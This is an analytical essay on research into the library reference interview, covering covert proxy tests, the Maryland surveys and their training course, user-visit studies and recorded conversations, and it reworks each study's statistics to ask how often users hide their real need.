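Halldorsson and Murfin (1977), in *The Performance of Professionals and Nonprofessionals in the Reference Interview*, mention an early test by Dorman Smith, who asked an indirect question at twenty libraries in the Boston area. His 1972 report found that communication in the reference interview seriously needed improvement. But a test with a single question can't show whether the staff interviewed badly in general or whether the need behind that question was unusually hard to detect. Later researchers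 wrote more indirect questions for their tests.

### Holding back the need

In 1986 the library at Brigham Young University in Utah took its professional librarians off the reference desks and left the work mainly to student assistants. The professionals would help only when a student decided that a question needed a specialist. The library's administration knew that service might suffer, and in March 1987 a committee ran a covert test. Hall (1987), in *An Evaluation of Reference Desk Service in the Brigham Young University Library*, gives the full list of questions and the instructions to the proxies. Fifteen library employees each asked one question at each of five desks, 75 in all. Sixty were ordinary questions. The other fifteen had three steps, and the committee called them "escalator questions". Four of them ran roughly like this:

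| Opening question | Revealed if the assistant asks | The need, revealed if he asks again |
|---|---|---|
| Where are your juvenile books? | Help in choosing a book about children with health problems | A book about a girl dying of cancer |
| Where is the PDR? My teacher said to look there for measles. | It is for an oral report in an English class | Nontechnical information for a lay audience |
| Could I use the *World Almanac*? | Statistics on college students | The average height of American women of college age |
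| Where can I find *Time* and *Newsweek*? | Articles from the last few months | Oliver North's stand on the Fifth Amendment |

The instructions specified when proxies could reveal each step of the question. If the assistant pointed to a shelf or handed over the source, the proxy had to accept the help, look around briefly to avoid suspicion, and leave without going back. If the assistant asked what the proxy was looking for, the proxy gave only the second step, and gave the third only if the assistant asked another question. Proxies carried the answers so they could respond sensibly, but they were not allowed to prompt the assistant or suggest a source.

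Whitlatch's complaint that passive proxies make librarians look worse than they are applies even more here, because the test depends on the proxy's silence. Many real users would tell the cancer story as soon as the assistant looked friendly. A proxy who did so would spoil the question, and one who answered too curtly would make it harder than a real user's. Under the instructions, each proxy with staged questions had five, so three people must have asked all fifteen, and one talkative proxy could have affected a third of the results. The proxies were also library employees, whom a student assistant might have recognized.

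A librarian can fail a staged question at two points. She may never reach the need, or she may reach it and then answer badly. Suppose that *r* is the chance that she reaches the need, and *a* the chance that she answers it correctly once she has. Some users will be lucky, because the thing they asked for happens to serve the need anyway. If *g* is the chance of that, the share of users who get what they need is

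*ra* + (1 − *r*)*g*.

A test with fixed questions measures only *a*. A library where *a* is 0.8 would do well on such a test. But if its staff reach only half of the hidden needs (*r* = 0.5) and *g* is 0.1, only 45 percent of users with a hidden need get what they need. Raising *a* to 0.9 through better searching would increase that share to 50 percent, while raising *r* to 0.9 instead would increase it to 73 percent. A library can see which to improve only if the researchers score *a* and *r* separately.

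The Brigham Young committee instead counted a staged question as correctly answered if the assistant asked enough to reach the third step, so finding the need was enough to pass. It also assumed that *g* was zero, which seems wrong for some of the questions. The PDR is a guide to prescription drugs and a poor place to read about measles, so the student who is simply shown the book won't find what they need. But another proxy asked for the PDR to look up codeine because she wanted to know whether to worry about the codeine in her Tylenol, and she could probably have found the answer there. The reader of *Time* and *Newsweek* would also have found Oliver North in them eventually. An assistant who took those two requests at face value may have wasted some of the user's time, but hardly deserved the same mark as one who sent a frightened child's aunt to browse the juvenile shelves.

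### What the student assistants missed

The committee sorted the fifteen staged questions into two kinds. In five, the proxy asked for information on a broad topic, and the student assistants asked for more detail every time. In the other ten, the proxy asked where to find a particular book or part of the library, and the students asked for more detail only five times. In the published study, *An Evaluation of Reference Desk Service*, Christensen, Benson and colleagues (1989) concluded that the students could probably conduct an interview well enough, but either did not recognize that a "where is" question might need one or were unwilling to question someone who seemed to know what he wanted.

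Those explanations call for different remedies. A student who does not notice the problem needs training. One who notices but feels he has no right to ask is following something like Wilson's face value rule, and the library needs to tell him that asking is part of the job. The test could not show which explanation applied, because a proxy can observe only that the student did not ask.

With only fifteen questions, the contrast could be due to chance. If the wording made no difference and the assistants failed to ask on five of the fifteen occasions, all five failures would fall among the ten "where is" questions about one time in twelve. The study's figures also show only whether the assistant negotiated, not how far the interview went. An assistant who asked one question and stopped at the second step may have counted as a success.

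The ordinary questions give the result some support. The committee judged that 52 of the 75 questions, including the fifteen staged ones, needed or could have benefited from clarification, and the assistants sought it for 31 of them. Without the staged questions, the figure was 21 of 37, or 57 percent, so the assistants did not do much worse than usual on the staged questions.

Overall, the assistants gave complete answers or appropriate referrals for 27 questions, or 36 percent. They did particularly badly when they named a source and left the proxy to use it alone. Two of the 16 questions handled this way ended in a complete and correct answer, compared with five of the ten for which the assistants also explained how to use the source. Hall takes this as a reason to show users how a source works, and it may well be one, but the scoring rule exaggerates the difference. Pointing in answer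 to "Where are your juvenile books?" counted as a failure, regardless of what the proxy then found on the shelves.

The students' supervisors seem not to have noticed the problem. The full-time assistants who worked beside the students rated their ability to negotiate questions 3.6 out of 5, while the professional librarians, who saw less of them, rated it 2.8. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the full-time assistants may not have known what a good interview looked like. Supervisors also see little evidence when a student misses what a patron needs.

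### Asking as a matter of routine

Halldorsson and Murfin had compared professional librarians with other staff ten years earlier, at two midwestern university libraries. At one, people without library degrees staffed an information center and could consult specialists. At the other, professionals did all the reference work. Seven investigators used 25 pairs of questions at each library. Murfin had drawn the questions from her experience at the desk.

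The first question in each pair was indirect. The investigator asked for either a broad area or a type of source. For example, he asked for the philosophy books when he wanted a quotation from Aristotle, and for an index to philosophy when he wanted something on lifestyles and architecture. Staff succeeded if they asked for more specific information within five minutes, even if they found nothing.

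Professionals probed on 10 of 11 requests for a broad area and 9 of 10 requests for a type of source. The other staff probed on 8 of the 11 and 5 of the 10. The other staff's rate on requests for a type of source was the same as that of the Brigham Young students on "where is" questions. The Brigham Young proxies tried to sound as if they knew exactly what they needed, but the investigators in the earlier study acted confused and said things like "I'm new here", so a lack of visible confusion doesn't explain why staff in that study failed to probe.

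The professionals may not have been better at noticing signs that a request hid a different need. When an investigator asked for an almanac to literature, the professionals tended to reply at once, almost by routine, "What type of thing do you want to look up?" The other staff tended to take the investigator to the catalog and look under almanacs. A routine question works even when the request gives no hint that anything is wrong. One nonprofessional did as well as any professional, and because each group worked in a different library, a local policy or one good department head could account for some of the gap between the groups.

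The investigator then put a second question to the same person, this time with a mistake in it. He might ask for the author Massaponti, meaning Maupassant, or for Shelley's poem "Agnes Eve", meaning Keats's "The Eve of St. Agnes". Here staff had to correct the error or show the user where to find the right information. Professionals did so without help on 13 of 25 questions, and nonprofessionals on 5. Referrals and consultations raised the totals to 15 and 7. (The paper gives the 15 as 67 percent, but it is 60.)

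The professionals asked nearly everyone what they were looking for but still solved only about half of the harder problems. They often noticed that something was wrong but did not pursue it. Halldorsson and Murfin thought librarians had got into the habit of interviewing users only until they could turn to a reference book, and of stopping if only a difficult conversation would help. Neither professionals nor nonprofessionals solved any question in which the mistake was not a misspelling and the staff member knew nothing about the subject. In one case, a nonprofessional passed the user's mistaken version of the question to a specialist, who accepted it without asking the user again.

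How much this matters to a library depends on how many of its users ask indirect questions. An earlier observational study by Murfin found that 25 percent of questions at an academic library were indirect in some way, and that staff resolved 73 percent of those. At those rates, about 7 percent of all users left with a need that staff had not uncovered. Dorothy Cole estimated that 21 percent of questions did not represent the user's need. Both estimates are well below the 40 percent that Ross used to argue for interviewing almost everyone. They are probably too low, because observers tend to miss indirect questions that staff answer smoothly as asked.

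A staged question can also be unfair. If the proxy gives no sign that the opening question is wrong, a librarian can discover the need only by questioning everybody, which Wilson thought an intrusion. A planted hint deals with this objection by providing a reason to ask. In the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2010, Weiner and colleagues described a study in which actors visited doctors and dropped hints of a life circumstance that changed the right treatment. For example, a patient whose asthma has got worse might mention that he recently lost his job. A doctor who asks about it could learn that he has stopped buying his inhaler, so prescribing a stronger one will not help him. If the researcher also sends an actor with the same symptoms but without the circumstance, he can see whether a doctor who fails has missed the hint or treats asthma badly in general. None of the library tests varied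 a case in this way.

### The Suffolk and Maryland surveys

Public libraries took part in much larger tests. In *The Test of Reference* (1980), which was based on a 1978 final report, Childers described a covert study of the Suffolk Cooperative Library System on Long Island. The study treated referrals unusually thoroughly. Childers explains in his later paper in Allen's collection that when a library sent the proxy to an outside source, the researchers asked that source the same question and scored the library on the source's answer.

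The Suffolk study is best known for its finding about interviews, which Charles Martell summarized in an editorial, *Performance at the Reference Desk* (1985). He wrote that in many situations staff failed to probe for the user's underlying need. He gave no rate, and "many" could mean a fifth of encounters or most of them, so the finding supports the other tests in a general way but cannot be compared with the 50 percent from Brigham Young. Martell also wrote that one library answered 85 percent of its questions incorrectly. That figure probably includes questions that the staff turned away, because Childers himself thought that librarians seldom gave wrong answers.

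The editorial also describes the first Maryland survey, but seems to get it wrong. Martell says that 55 percent of the answers were correct, 5.7 percent were wrong, and problems of question negotiation accounted for the rest. If so, nearly 40 percent of the questions failed because staff had not found out what the user wanted, and Maryland would be by far the best evidence for the importance of the interview.

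The detailed results, which Dudak reprints, do not show this. In 10.1 percent of cases the librarian supplied a source that contained the answer, and in another 8.4 percent the librarian gave directions within the library that led to it. These librarians, almost half of Martell's remainder, must have understood the question. The rest of the remainder consists of partial answers, directions that did not help, referrals outside the library, and cases where the user got nothing. Some of these librarians may well have misunderstood what the proxy wanted, and others may have searched badly or given up. The results can't distinguish these causes because the categories cover only how each encounter ended.

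*Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service* (Dyson, 1999) gives the history of the surveys. Dyson worked for Maryland's education department, whose library division ran them. In 1981 several library administrators asked the division for help measuring reference work, and it tried out the covert method in five library systems. In 1983 it tested 60 branches in 22 of the state's 24 public library systems. Each branch received the same 40 questions, half by telephone and half in person. The state repeated the survey three times, the last in 1994, and asked more than 11,000 questions altogether.

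The division wanted to know what made the difference between a right answer and a failure. It looked first at what libraries usually ask for money to buy. The size of the reference collection did not predict success, and neither did the size of the staff, how busy they were or how long they spent on the question. The librarian's behavior did. Arthur (1990), in *Peer Coaching in a University Reference Department*, lists the behaviors most strongly associated with correct answers:

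- probing for more detail, paraphrasing the question and asking open questions
- showing interest in the question
- seeming comfortable with it
- following up at the end

Arthur notes that a few basic reference works contained the answers to all the questions, which makes the finding about collections less surprising. If every branch owned those works, a larger collection could not have helped. A user with an obscure question might still do much better at a large library.

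The finding about behavior also needs careful interpretation, because a librarian's knowledge can produce both the behavior and the answer. A librarian who knows exactly where to look for a fact will seem comfortable and interested, and will be happy to check at the end that the user is satisfied. One who is lost will look uneasy and may be glad to see the user go. Training that librarian to seem friendlier would not teach him the sources.

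This explanation fits probing less well, since a librarian who already knows what to do has less reason to ask. But how probing could raise the score depends on how the questions were worded. If the proxies opened with a broad question and withheld the details, as at Brigham Young, librarians could reach the answer only by probing. If the proxies asked complete factual questions, there was nothing to uncover, and the librarians who probed may just have been more conscientious. Neither Dyson nor Arthur describes the proxies as starting with a broad question and withholding the details.

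### Whether the training worked

The division turned the behaviors into a checklist of "Model Reference Behaviors" and built a three-day course around it, called "Better Communication Equals Better Reference". Participants took turns as librarian, user and observer, using real users' questions. They did assignments before the course and between its sessions. Dyson knew that people often don't apply what they learn in a course at work, so the division had managers coach the staff and asked participants to write action plans. The division relied most on peer coaching, in which two colleagues agree to help each other practice the new skills until the skills stop feeling awkward.

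More than two hundred staff in fourteen library systems took the course. The division then retested the same sixty branches. Trained librarians answered more than 77 percent of the questions correctly, and untrained librarians 60 percent. Dyson says that the study tested a treatment group and a comparison group before and after the training, and that analysis of the variables showed that the course caused the difference.

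The gap is too large to dismiss as luck. If both groups received the same questions, as in 1983, the choice of questions cannot explain it either, so the problem with Hernon and McClure's short list does not arise. The comparison's weakness is that nothing in Dyson's account suggests the state assigned people to the groups at random. A library system that sends its staff away for three days probably cares about reference work already, and an ambitious librarian is more likely to go than one close to retirement. Dyson also reports strong anecdotal evidence that supervisors at the best-performing library supported the new behaviors, and such supervisors might have raised the score even without the course.

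Scores from before the course would help to settle this, but only if they were given separately for the two groups. Dyson gives only the combined average of 55 percent, which is consistent with either a large or a small effect. If both groups began at 55 percent, the trained staff gained 22 points and the untrained 5, so the course may have added 17. But the average would also be 55 if the groups were equal in size and those who later took the course began at 60 percent and the others at 50. In that case the trained staff gained 17 points and the untrained 10, so the course may have added only 7.

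The later surveys have the same difficulty. By 1994 the state's lowest-scoring library system did better than the highest-scoring one had done in 1983, and librarians who used the model behaviors again tended to do well. Dyson conceded that "our users may not have noticed the difference". The improvement is what one would expect if the course worked, but eleven years had passed, and the libraries knew by then what kind of test the state ran.

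Other libraries copied the method because of the Maryland results. At Temple University in Philadelphia, the reference department ran a peer coaching program for a semester in 1989. According to Arthur, each participant chose a colleague as coach and agreed with them in writing on which behaviors to work on. The coach then watched the participant at the desk and gave comments. Staff said the coaching made them more aware of how they negotiated questions. Some also found that when the desk was busy, users kept asking the coach for help. The program is further evidence that librarians will tolerate coaching, but nobody tested whether it improved the answers users got.

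Hernon and McClure tested staff in general reference and government documents departments, trained them, and tested them again. According to Childers's paper in Allen's collection, this was probably the best-known experiment of its kind, and the training had no effect.

Childers devotes one sentence to the experiment and gives no numbers, so it is hard to say how strongly it contradicts the Maryland results. A small experiment could easily miss a real improvement. With 100 questions before the training and 100 after, and a true rate near 55 percent, the margin of error on the change is about 14 points either way, so a gain of 7 points, the lower of the two figures above, would usually go undetected. The result also depends on what the training covered. If it was a course in interviewing, and the retest used short factual questions of the kind Hernon and McClure preferred, it could have done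 little to raise the score.

The Maryland course probably did some good. It made people practice specific behaviors and had colleagues remind them afterward, and the difference between the groups was large. But 17 points is better read as an upper estimate, and given Hernon and McClure's contrary result, a much smaller effect is quite possible. Since a state could not train everyone at once anyway, it could have measured the effect at little extra cost by choosing at random which branches to train first, then testing all of them before the second group was trained. Staged questions would have shown whether trained staff uncovered more hidden needs or had only become better at looking things up.

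## Reports from users who brought their own questions

Other researchers sent visitors to libraries with questions of their own. Unlike proxies given staged questions, these visitors had a use for the answers. The staff did not know that anyone would write up the visit, and afterward the visitor judged how it went. Bidwell mentions a Canadian student who wanted information about jet lag and was offered books on flying a light aircraft. The student had a real need and knew that the books did not meet it, so nobody had to invent a need or decide beforehand what would satisfy it.

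### Willingness to return

When every visitor brings a different question, researchers cannot prepare a common answer key, so they need another measure of success. In 1989, Joan Durrance introduced one known as willingness to return. According to Jardine's *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story* (1995), Durrance's students, who were in library school, posed as users in a variety of libraries and then filled in a questionnaire. Durrance counted a visit as a success if the student would take another question to the same staff member. By Bidwell's account, 63 percent would.

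Durrance argued in *Factors That Influence Reference Success* (1995) that this measure avoids the limitations of judging librarians mainly by accuracy. It works for the many questions that have no single correct answer. It can also detect failures that an answer key misses, such as an accurate answer that is too difficult for the user or comes too late.

But the measure depends heavily on the librarian's manner. Durrance's students often forgave weak interviewing and even inaccurate answers, but they were less forgiving of staff who seemed uninterested, judged the topic or made them uncomfortable. Users can tell whether a librarian was friendly but often cannot tell whether the answer was right, so manner would dominate their ratings even if they cared more about the answer. *A Reference for That* (Sosulski and Tyckoson, 2017) therefore goes too far in concluding from Durrance's work that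 users value personal service and not the content of the answer.

The result also depends on who is asked. In 1993 Jardine put much the same question to ordinary users at the University at Albany, and 99 out of 100 said they would return to the librarian. The staff knew about the survey, and a graduate student handed out the forms from behind the reference desk. Jardine thought the librarians were too busy to be artificially helpful, but they may still have made some extra effort to be friendly during the two weeks. The users were also probably more lenient than Durrance's students. Nearly a third said the librarian had not encouraged them to ask for further help, yet 90 percent of that group were satisfied or very satisfied. Part of the 36-point gap between the two studies must come from differences between the people judging the service, so the 99 percent does not show that Albany's service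 was exceptional.

### The Library Visit Study

The longest series of such visits began as a class exercise at the University of Western Ontario. Patricia Dewdney and Catherine Ross, later joined by Kirsti Nilsen, wanted beginning library students to learn what it feels like to be a user. According to Nilsen, each student chose a Canadian library and asked a question that interested them and was unrelated to the course. The student then wrote a step-by-step account of the visit, noted what had helped and what had not, and completed a questionnaire. The researchers counted a visit as successful only if the student answered "yes" when asked whether they would return to the same staff member, so "not sure" counted as a failure.

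Students made 261 visits to reference desks in two phases, from 1991 to 1993 and from 1998 to 2000, and were willing to return after 65 percent of them. The rate rose from 60 percent in the first phase to 69 percent in the second, but with about 100 visits in the first and 161 in the second, chance alone could produce a difference that large. The rate was higher at university libraries (75 percent) than at public ones (61 percent), though this may only be because students feel more at home in a university library.

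Because the students chose their own questions, the overall rate does not depend on a short list of questions, whereas Hernon and McClure's rate did. The visits were not a random sample, since the students picked both the libraries and the questions. If they had been, the margin of error would have been about 6 points either way.

Staff held a reference interview in 129 of the visits, or 49 percent, under a generous counting rule. A visit counted if any staff member, at any point, asked even one question intended to find out more about the need. The question could come from a second librarian after the student had given up on the first, which mattered because 31 percent of visitors in the first phase dealt with more than one librarian. A closed question such as "Are you writing a paper on this topic?" counted, as did repeating the user's key words and pausing for more. "Do you know how to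 use the catalogue?" did not count, because the answer gives no information about the need.

In the other half of the visits, staff asked no questions about what the student wanted. Durrance found that fewer than one in five staff members negotiated the question, though she probably required more than one question to count as negotiation. Neither figure shows how many of these visits needed an interview. The students knew both what they had first asked and what they wanted, so the researchers could have counted how often the two differed. That count would have been direct evidence on the dispute between Ross and Hauptman, but Nilsen doesn't report one.

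### Three failures behind the bad visits

The researchers found the same three problems in the accounts of students who were unwilling to return. Staff had taken the opening question at face value, made an unmonitored referral, or failed to ask a follow-up question at the end.

Unmonitored referrals occurred in 96 of the 261 desk visits, or 37 percent. Some users find what they need this way, but the librarian never hears from those who don't. One student in Bidwell's New Zealand study received a call number for all of the roughly thirty books on a topic. The student checked the index of each and found nothing that answered the real question. Bidwell points out that if users don't report such errors, staff may go on making them indefinitely.

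Going to the shelves with the user would prevent many of these failures, but it leaves the desk empty. Durrance found that when users had to wait at an unattended desk, fewer than one in five would go back to the same librarian. Inviting the user to return takes much less of the librarian's time. One New Zealand librarian handed over a list of numbers and said, "Come back if you don't find what you want", and the student felt comfortable approaching her again. Another student, whom two librarians sent to the shelves without such an invitation, found little of use and would not have gone back to either.

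Nilsen's 2004 paper is inconsistent about how often staff followed up. The table lists 36 percent as the share of desk visits without follow-up, but the text gives it as the share with follow-up. The text is probably right. Bidwell reports that in the first phase students described a clear follow-up question in 36.4 percent of visits, and Nilsen's conclusion treats the matching online figure, 30 percent, as the share with follow-up. If so, about 64 percent of desk visits had no follow-up, even when an invitation to come back counted. Following up takes little effort, and librarians in Maryland who asked whether they had answered the question were right 76 percent of the time, against 52 percent for those who did not.

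These failures are less closely linked to dissatisfaction than the list suggests. Only 35 percent of students were unwilling to return, but 51 percent had no interview, so at least 16 percent of all visits ended with a student who had no interview but was willing to return. By the same reasoning, at least 29 percent ended with a student who had no follow-up but was willing to return. The real figures are probably higher. Nilsen does not compare how often each failure occurred in good and bad visits, so we cannot tell how much each one matters.

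### Online visits

In 2003 the study examined libraries' online services. Advanced students made 42 visits, 27 by e-mail and 15 by chat, and 62 percent were willing to return. Two of the e-mails got no reply, so Nilsen checked the other 40 visits for reference interviews and found them in eight, or 20 percent.

The paper's conclusion then wrongly gives 20 percent as the interview rate for chat alone. All eight interviews took place in chats, so the chat rate was 53 percent, slightly higher than at the desk. None of the 25 answered e-mails included an interview, even though a summary of the user's request would have counted as one.

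| | Desk | E-mail | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 261 | 27 | 15 |
| Student willing to return | 65% | 56% | 73% |
| Staff held an interview | 49% | 0 of 25 answered | 8 of 15 (53%) |

With only 15 chats, the true interview rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 75 percent. All eight interviews came from the 11 chats with university libraries, and none from the four with public libraries. Eight of the 11 university chat users were willing to return, but Nilsen does not say whether they were the eight who had been interviewed.

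The correction changes the likely explanation. Delay seems to explain why staff skipped the interview in e-mail better than Nilsen's suggestion that typing is tedious. Staff typed in the chats too, and interviewed there about as often as they did in person. Asking a question by e-mail may postpone the answer by a day, which makes guessing tempting. People writing an e-mail also have time to describe what they need, so some of those messages may have required no interview.

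Unmonitored referrals looked less common online, at 28 percent, but the rule for counting them was more lenient. If a librarian wrote "Here's a good site", Nilsen assumed that the librarian had checked it. Online, an unmonitored referral is usually a list of web addresses that the user is urged to try. Nilsen did not count a closing "Hope this helps!" as follow-up, because it hardly encourages the user to write back if the answer didn't help.

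The study later reached 85 online visits. *Virtual versus Face-to-Face Reference* (2005) and Nilsen's *Comparing users' perspectives of in-person and virtual reference* (2006) both report lower satisfaction online than at the desk, with the same three failures. Nilsen and Ross wrote that the reference interview "has almost disappeared" in the online accounts. If most of the later visits were again by e-mail, that description may fit e-mail much better than chat.

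The larger number of visits makes the lower satisfaction more credible, though with 85 visits against 261, a gap of less than about 12 points could still be due to chance. The desk visitors were also in their first term and had not yet studied interviewing, while the first online visitors had already taken a course in it and may have been harder to please. The online questionnaire asked whether visitors would return to the site, not to the person who had helped them, and someone might avoid a curt librarian but still use the service again.

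### The New Zealand replication

Bidwell repeated the exercise in 2003 with distance students at the Open Polytechnic of New Zealand, who lived all over the country. Of 116 eligible students, 58 completed the questionnaire. Of these, 28 (48.3 percent) said they would return to the same staff member, 18 said they would not, 11 were unsure and one did not answer. The 48.3 percent rate counts the unsure students as failures. Among the 46 who said yes or no, the rate was 61 percent.

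The students rated 51.7 percent of the staff as friendly to some degree, but only 37.9 percent of the students found the visit satisfactory to any degree. At least six of the 28 willing students were therefore not satisfied with it. About 40 percent rated the answer as helpful. Only 15.5 percent thought the librarian had completely understood what they wanted, and 17.2 percent thought the librarian had not understood at all.

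New Zealand's librarians may have been no worse than Canada's. Bidwell suspected that students with unremarkable visits were less interested in taking part. The whole class would have matched the Canadian figure of 65 percent willing to return if about 82 percent of those who did not complete the questionnaire had been willing. That rate is high but possible if most of their visits were uneventful. In the first Canadian phase, by contrast, the response rate was almost 90 percent.

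Only 11 of 59 New Zealand students (19 percent) reported having no interview, compared with 51 percent in Canada, but this difference cannot show that New Zealand staff asked more questions. Bidwell used the same one-question threshold, but she relied on clear statements in the students' accounts, so a student who did not mention an interview would not have been among the 11.

Some of the students' questions were less natural than the design implies. The New Zealand course encouraged students to ask something general enough to require an interview, and some made their opening questions deliberately vague. One student asked only for information about grapes. The librarian asked whether these were grapes for wine, learned that they were table grapes, and then found out that the student wanted to grow them and where. Another student opened with an ambiguous question and watched the librarian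 search the catalog for the wrong subject without asking anything. These visits resemble the staged questions at Brigham Young, except that the students had some interest in the answers. They are good evidence of how staff handle vague questions, but not of how often users ask them.

### What the visitors could judge

Library students know what good service looks like, and an assignment to evaluate a visit encourages them to find fault. But they are also more persistent and articulate than most people, and Dewdney and Ross thought real users might fare worse. Bidwell noticed that many of her students excused poor service because the library was busy, or even blamed themselves. It is hard to say whether these effects make service look better or worse overall, so the rates of 48 to 69 percent should not be taken as estimates for the general public.

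The students' training is a more serious problem for the list of three failures. The New Zealand course encouraged students to read Dewdney and Ross's article on the first Canadian visits, which describes staff taking questions at face value and making unmonitored referrals. Students who had read it would naturally look for those faults and use them to explain a disappointing visit. Their similar complaints are therefore only partly independent support for the Canadian findings.

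The accounts are most useful for showing what users do not say at the desk. Bidwell quotes a case from Marie Radford's 1999 study of academic libraries, in which a librarian gave a student a short demonstration of a psychology database. The librarian believed the student had found what she wanted, "because she said she had what she needed", and a recording of the conversation would probably have supported that view. But the student told Radford that the librarian had given her a blank stare and had not wanted to help.

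A friendly visit can also hide a misunderstanding. One New Zealand parent dealt with three librarians. The second made the parent feel included but asked too few questions and misunderstood what the parent needed. The third asked the child's age, walked around the shelves with the parent and offered other books when the first ones did not seem right. The parent could compare the two only because there was a third librarian.

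Most visitors have no such comparison, and nobody independently checked the answers they received. Nilsen's 2004 paper excludes correctness by design. Students who chose a subject they already knew could catch some errors, but people usually ask a librarian about things they don't know, and they may go home believing that the library had nothing better to offer.

For one New Zealand student, a librarian identified three books, none of them in the building, then wrote down a call number and pointed to shelves that held nothing close to it. The student stayed, searched alone, and found useful encyclopedia entries, one with a diagram, and three magazine articles through the library's catalog.

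## What recorded conversations show

The students in the Library Visit Study picked their questions for a class assignment. Recordings of ordinary conversations capture the questions that users would have asked anyway, in their usual proportions. In a covert test, the researcher decides beforehand how many questions will differ from the user's underlying need, whereas recordings can show how often this happens at a real desk, provided the need comes out in the conversation.

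### How often the question changes

Mary Jo Lynch recorded reference interviews in public libraries for her doctoral thesis and published the results in *Library Quarterly* in 1978. Patricia Dewdney taped librarians at work for her 1986 thesis, which was an experiment in training them to interview. *Oranges and peaches* (Dewdney and Michell, 1996) cites both studies as suggesting that about half of opening questions require a reference interview.

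The 50 percent includes questions that are merely vague, so it does not mean that half of all users ask for the wrong thing. A user may ask for the right statistics, for example, without saying which year they want. The similar figure from Canada, where staff held an interview in 49 percent of visits, measures what staff did, and they may not have interviewed the users who needed it.

Nordlie's *User revealment* (1999) came closer to measuring the gap. Six librarians at a medium-sized Norwegian public library taped 170 conversations over five days. Users could read about the recording on posters, and nobody asked to have it turned off. Half the conversations were about a subject, and Nordlie transcribed 50 of these. Between 60 and 70 percent of the users in the transcripts substantially changed their question during the conversation.

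In most cases the question became more specific. One man asked for a book on dragon ships and stave churches, but he actually wanted pictures of the carved figures on the front of the ships, because he was preparing for a dragon boat festival. A woman asked for material on events in 1895. The librarian began looking for general books on nineteenth-century history, but the woman was preparing for a hundredth birthday and left with photocopies of the local newspaper from 1895.

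The rate is high partly because of how Nordlie chose the transcripts. He included only conversations in which the user and librarian said more to each other than the opening question and a discussion of what the librarian had found. If the other 35 subject inquiries had no such exchange, their users had little opportunity to change their question. The 30 to 35 changed questions make up 35 to 41 percent of all the subject inquiries and 18 to 21 percent of all the conversations. The true shares may be higher, since some of the conversations he left out may also have included a change.

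| Estimate | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and Dewdney | The question required an interview | Opening questions | About 50% |
| Nordlie | The user substantially changed the question | 50 subject inquiries with some exchange | 60–70% |
| Nordlie, recalculated | The same | All 85 subject inquiries | At least 35–41% |
| Nordlie, recalculated | The same | All 170 conversations | At least 18–21% |
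| Murfin | The question was indirect in some way | Questions at an academic library | 25% |
| Cole | The question did not represent the need | Reference questions | 21% |

One figure from the same tapes is thus close to the 40 percent that Ross used to argue for interviewing almost everyone, and another is close to the older estimates of 21 and 25 percent. Much of the disagreement over how often users ask for something other than what they need may come from counting different sets of questions.

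### Who brings the need out

Users changed their question on their own initiative as often as they did in reply to a librarian. Some did so spontaneously, and others after seeing what the librarian had found. The librarians asked an average of 2.4 questions per conversation, and 85 percent of these were closed. The kind of question made no visible difference to the result. Only 6 percent of the librarians' questions were about the user's purpose, but purpose made up 30 percent of what users volunteered and led to most changes in the direction of the search.

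Taylor's interviewees were therefore right about how much the user's purpose matters, but these librarians mostly learned the purpose without asking. The librarian who asked the fewest questions had the longest conversations, and users were at least as satisfied with that librarian as with any other. Nordlie attributes this to the librarian's evident interest in the users' problems. With only six librarians in the study, it may just reflect one person's skill at conversation.

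Researchers who count an interview only when the librarian asks questions will miss needs that users volunteer. The finding also weakens the case for asking everyone. Some users with a hidden need will reveal it anyway, so the chance that a question uncovers a need the librarian would have missed is lower than the share of users who have one. If 40 percent of subject inquiries involve a hidden need and half of those users would volunteer it, the chance is at most 20 percent. A thirty-second question then saves time on average only if a wrong answer wastes more than two and a half minutes. Even a short trip to the shelves takes about that long, so Ross's conclusion still holds for subject inquiries, though by a smaller margin.

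The users had plenty of time to volunteer information. In every transcribed conversation the librarian went to the shelves with the user, and the two spent about three-quarters of their time there. Canadian staff, by contrast, made unmonitored referrals in 37 percent of visits. The Norwegian librarians knew they were being recorded, which may have made them more attentive. Nordlie also chose conversations with some back-and-forth, which probably excluded the most perfunctory ones.

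On the tapes, the Norwegian users opened with general questions but needed little prompting to describe their need in detail, which suggests that they had known it all along. People asking on behalf of someone else gave a fuller description at the start but could not clarify it when the librarian asked. This is evidence against Belkin's explanation that users start with general questions because they cannot specify information they do not have. The evidence is limited, however, because users who could not say what they needed would be less likely to appear among the changed questions.

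Dewdney and Michell offer two other explanations. One, from the linguist Thomas Eichman, is that users ask their first question mainly to make contact. They want to know whether this is the right place and whether the librarian is willing to help, and a few words are enough for that. The other is that users picture the library as a set of places, each holding one subject or format. They assume they can find the answer themselves once they reach the right place, so they ask where the law section is, or for the *World Almanac*. That would explain why the "where is" questions at Brigham Young sounded natural and why student assistants readily answered them with directions.

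### Misheard and garbled questions

Sometimes users know what they need but ask for it in the wrong words. Dewdney and Michell took their title from a story about an undergraduate who wanted Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* but demanded a book called *Oranges and Peaches*. When the librarian could not find it in the catalog, the student grew angry and said that the library was supposed to have hundreds of copies and that his professor called it the Bible of evolution.

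They drew on several hundred records of reference interviews that had gone wrong. Most of their examples came from librarians at workshops and from 26 long interviews with experienced public library staff. They sorted the accidents into four classes, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. The librarian knows she has misheard and asks the user to repeat the question.
2. The librarian misunderstands without noticing. One heard "house plans" when the user had said "house plants".
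3. The user repeats something he misheard earlier, as with *Oranges and Peaches*.
4. The user remembers the meaning but not the words, and asks for "Animal Graveyard" instead of *Pet Sematary*.

Repeating the request aloud quickly fixes problems of the second class, since a user who hears "house plans" can object at once. It would not have helped the student, who would have confirmed the wrong title. The librarian needed to know where the title came from or what it was for. Typing prevents most mishearings, so chat services and AI assistants should see fewer problems of the first two classes, but it doesn't prevent the other two.

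Dewdney and Michell did not try to measure how often such accidents happen. They collected examples until they found no new types, so we can't infer much from the number of stories of each type. The collection also consists mainly of accidents that someone eventually noticed. In one, an older woman who had trouble walking asked for the globe, and the librarian, thinking of the newspaper, sent her to another floor. If the student had walked away quietly, the librarian would have remembered only a request for a book the library did not own.

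### Chat transcripts and expert judges

Chat services keep a transcript of every conversation, so researchers no longer need to record conversations at the desk. *Seeking Synchronicity*, a joint project of the library cooperative OCLC and Rutgers University, analyzed 850 of these transcripts. Radford and Connaway developed the project's coding scheme. For each clarification, coders record whether the librarian or the user made it and whether it came before, during or after the search. They also note whether the librarian's question was open or closed and whether it was a prepared script.

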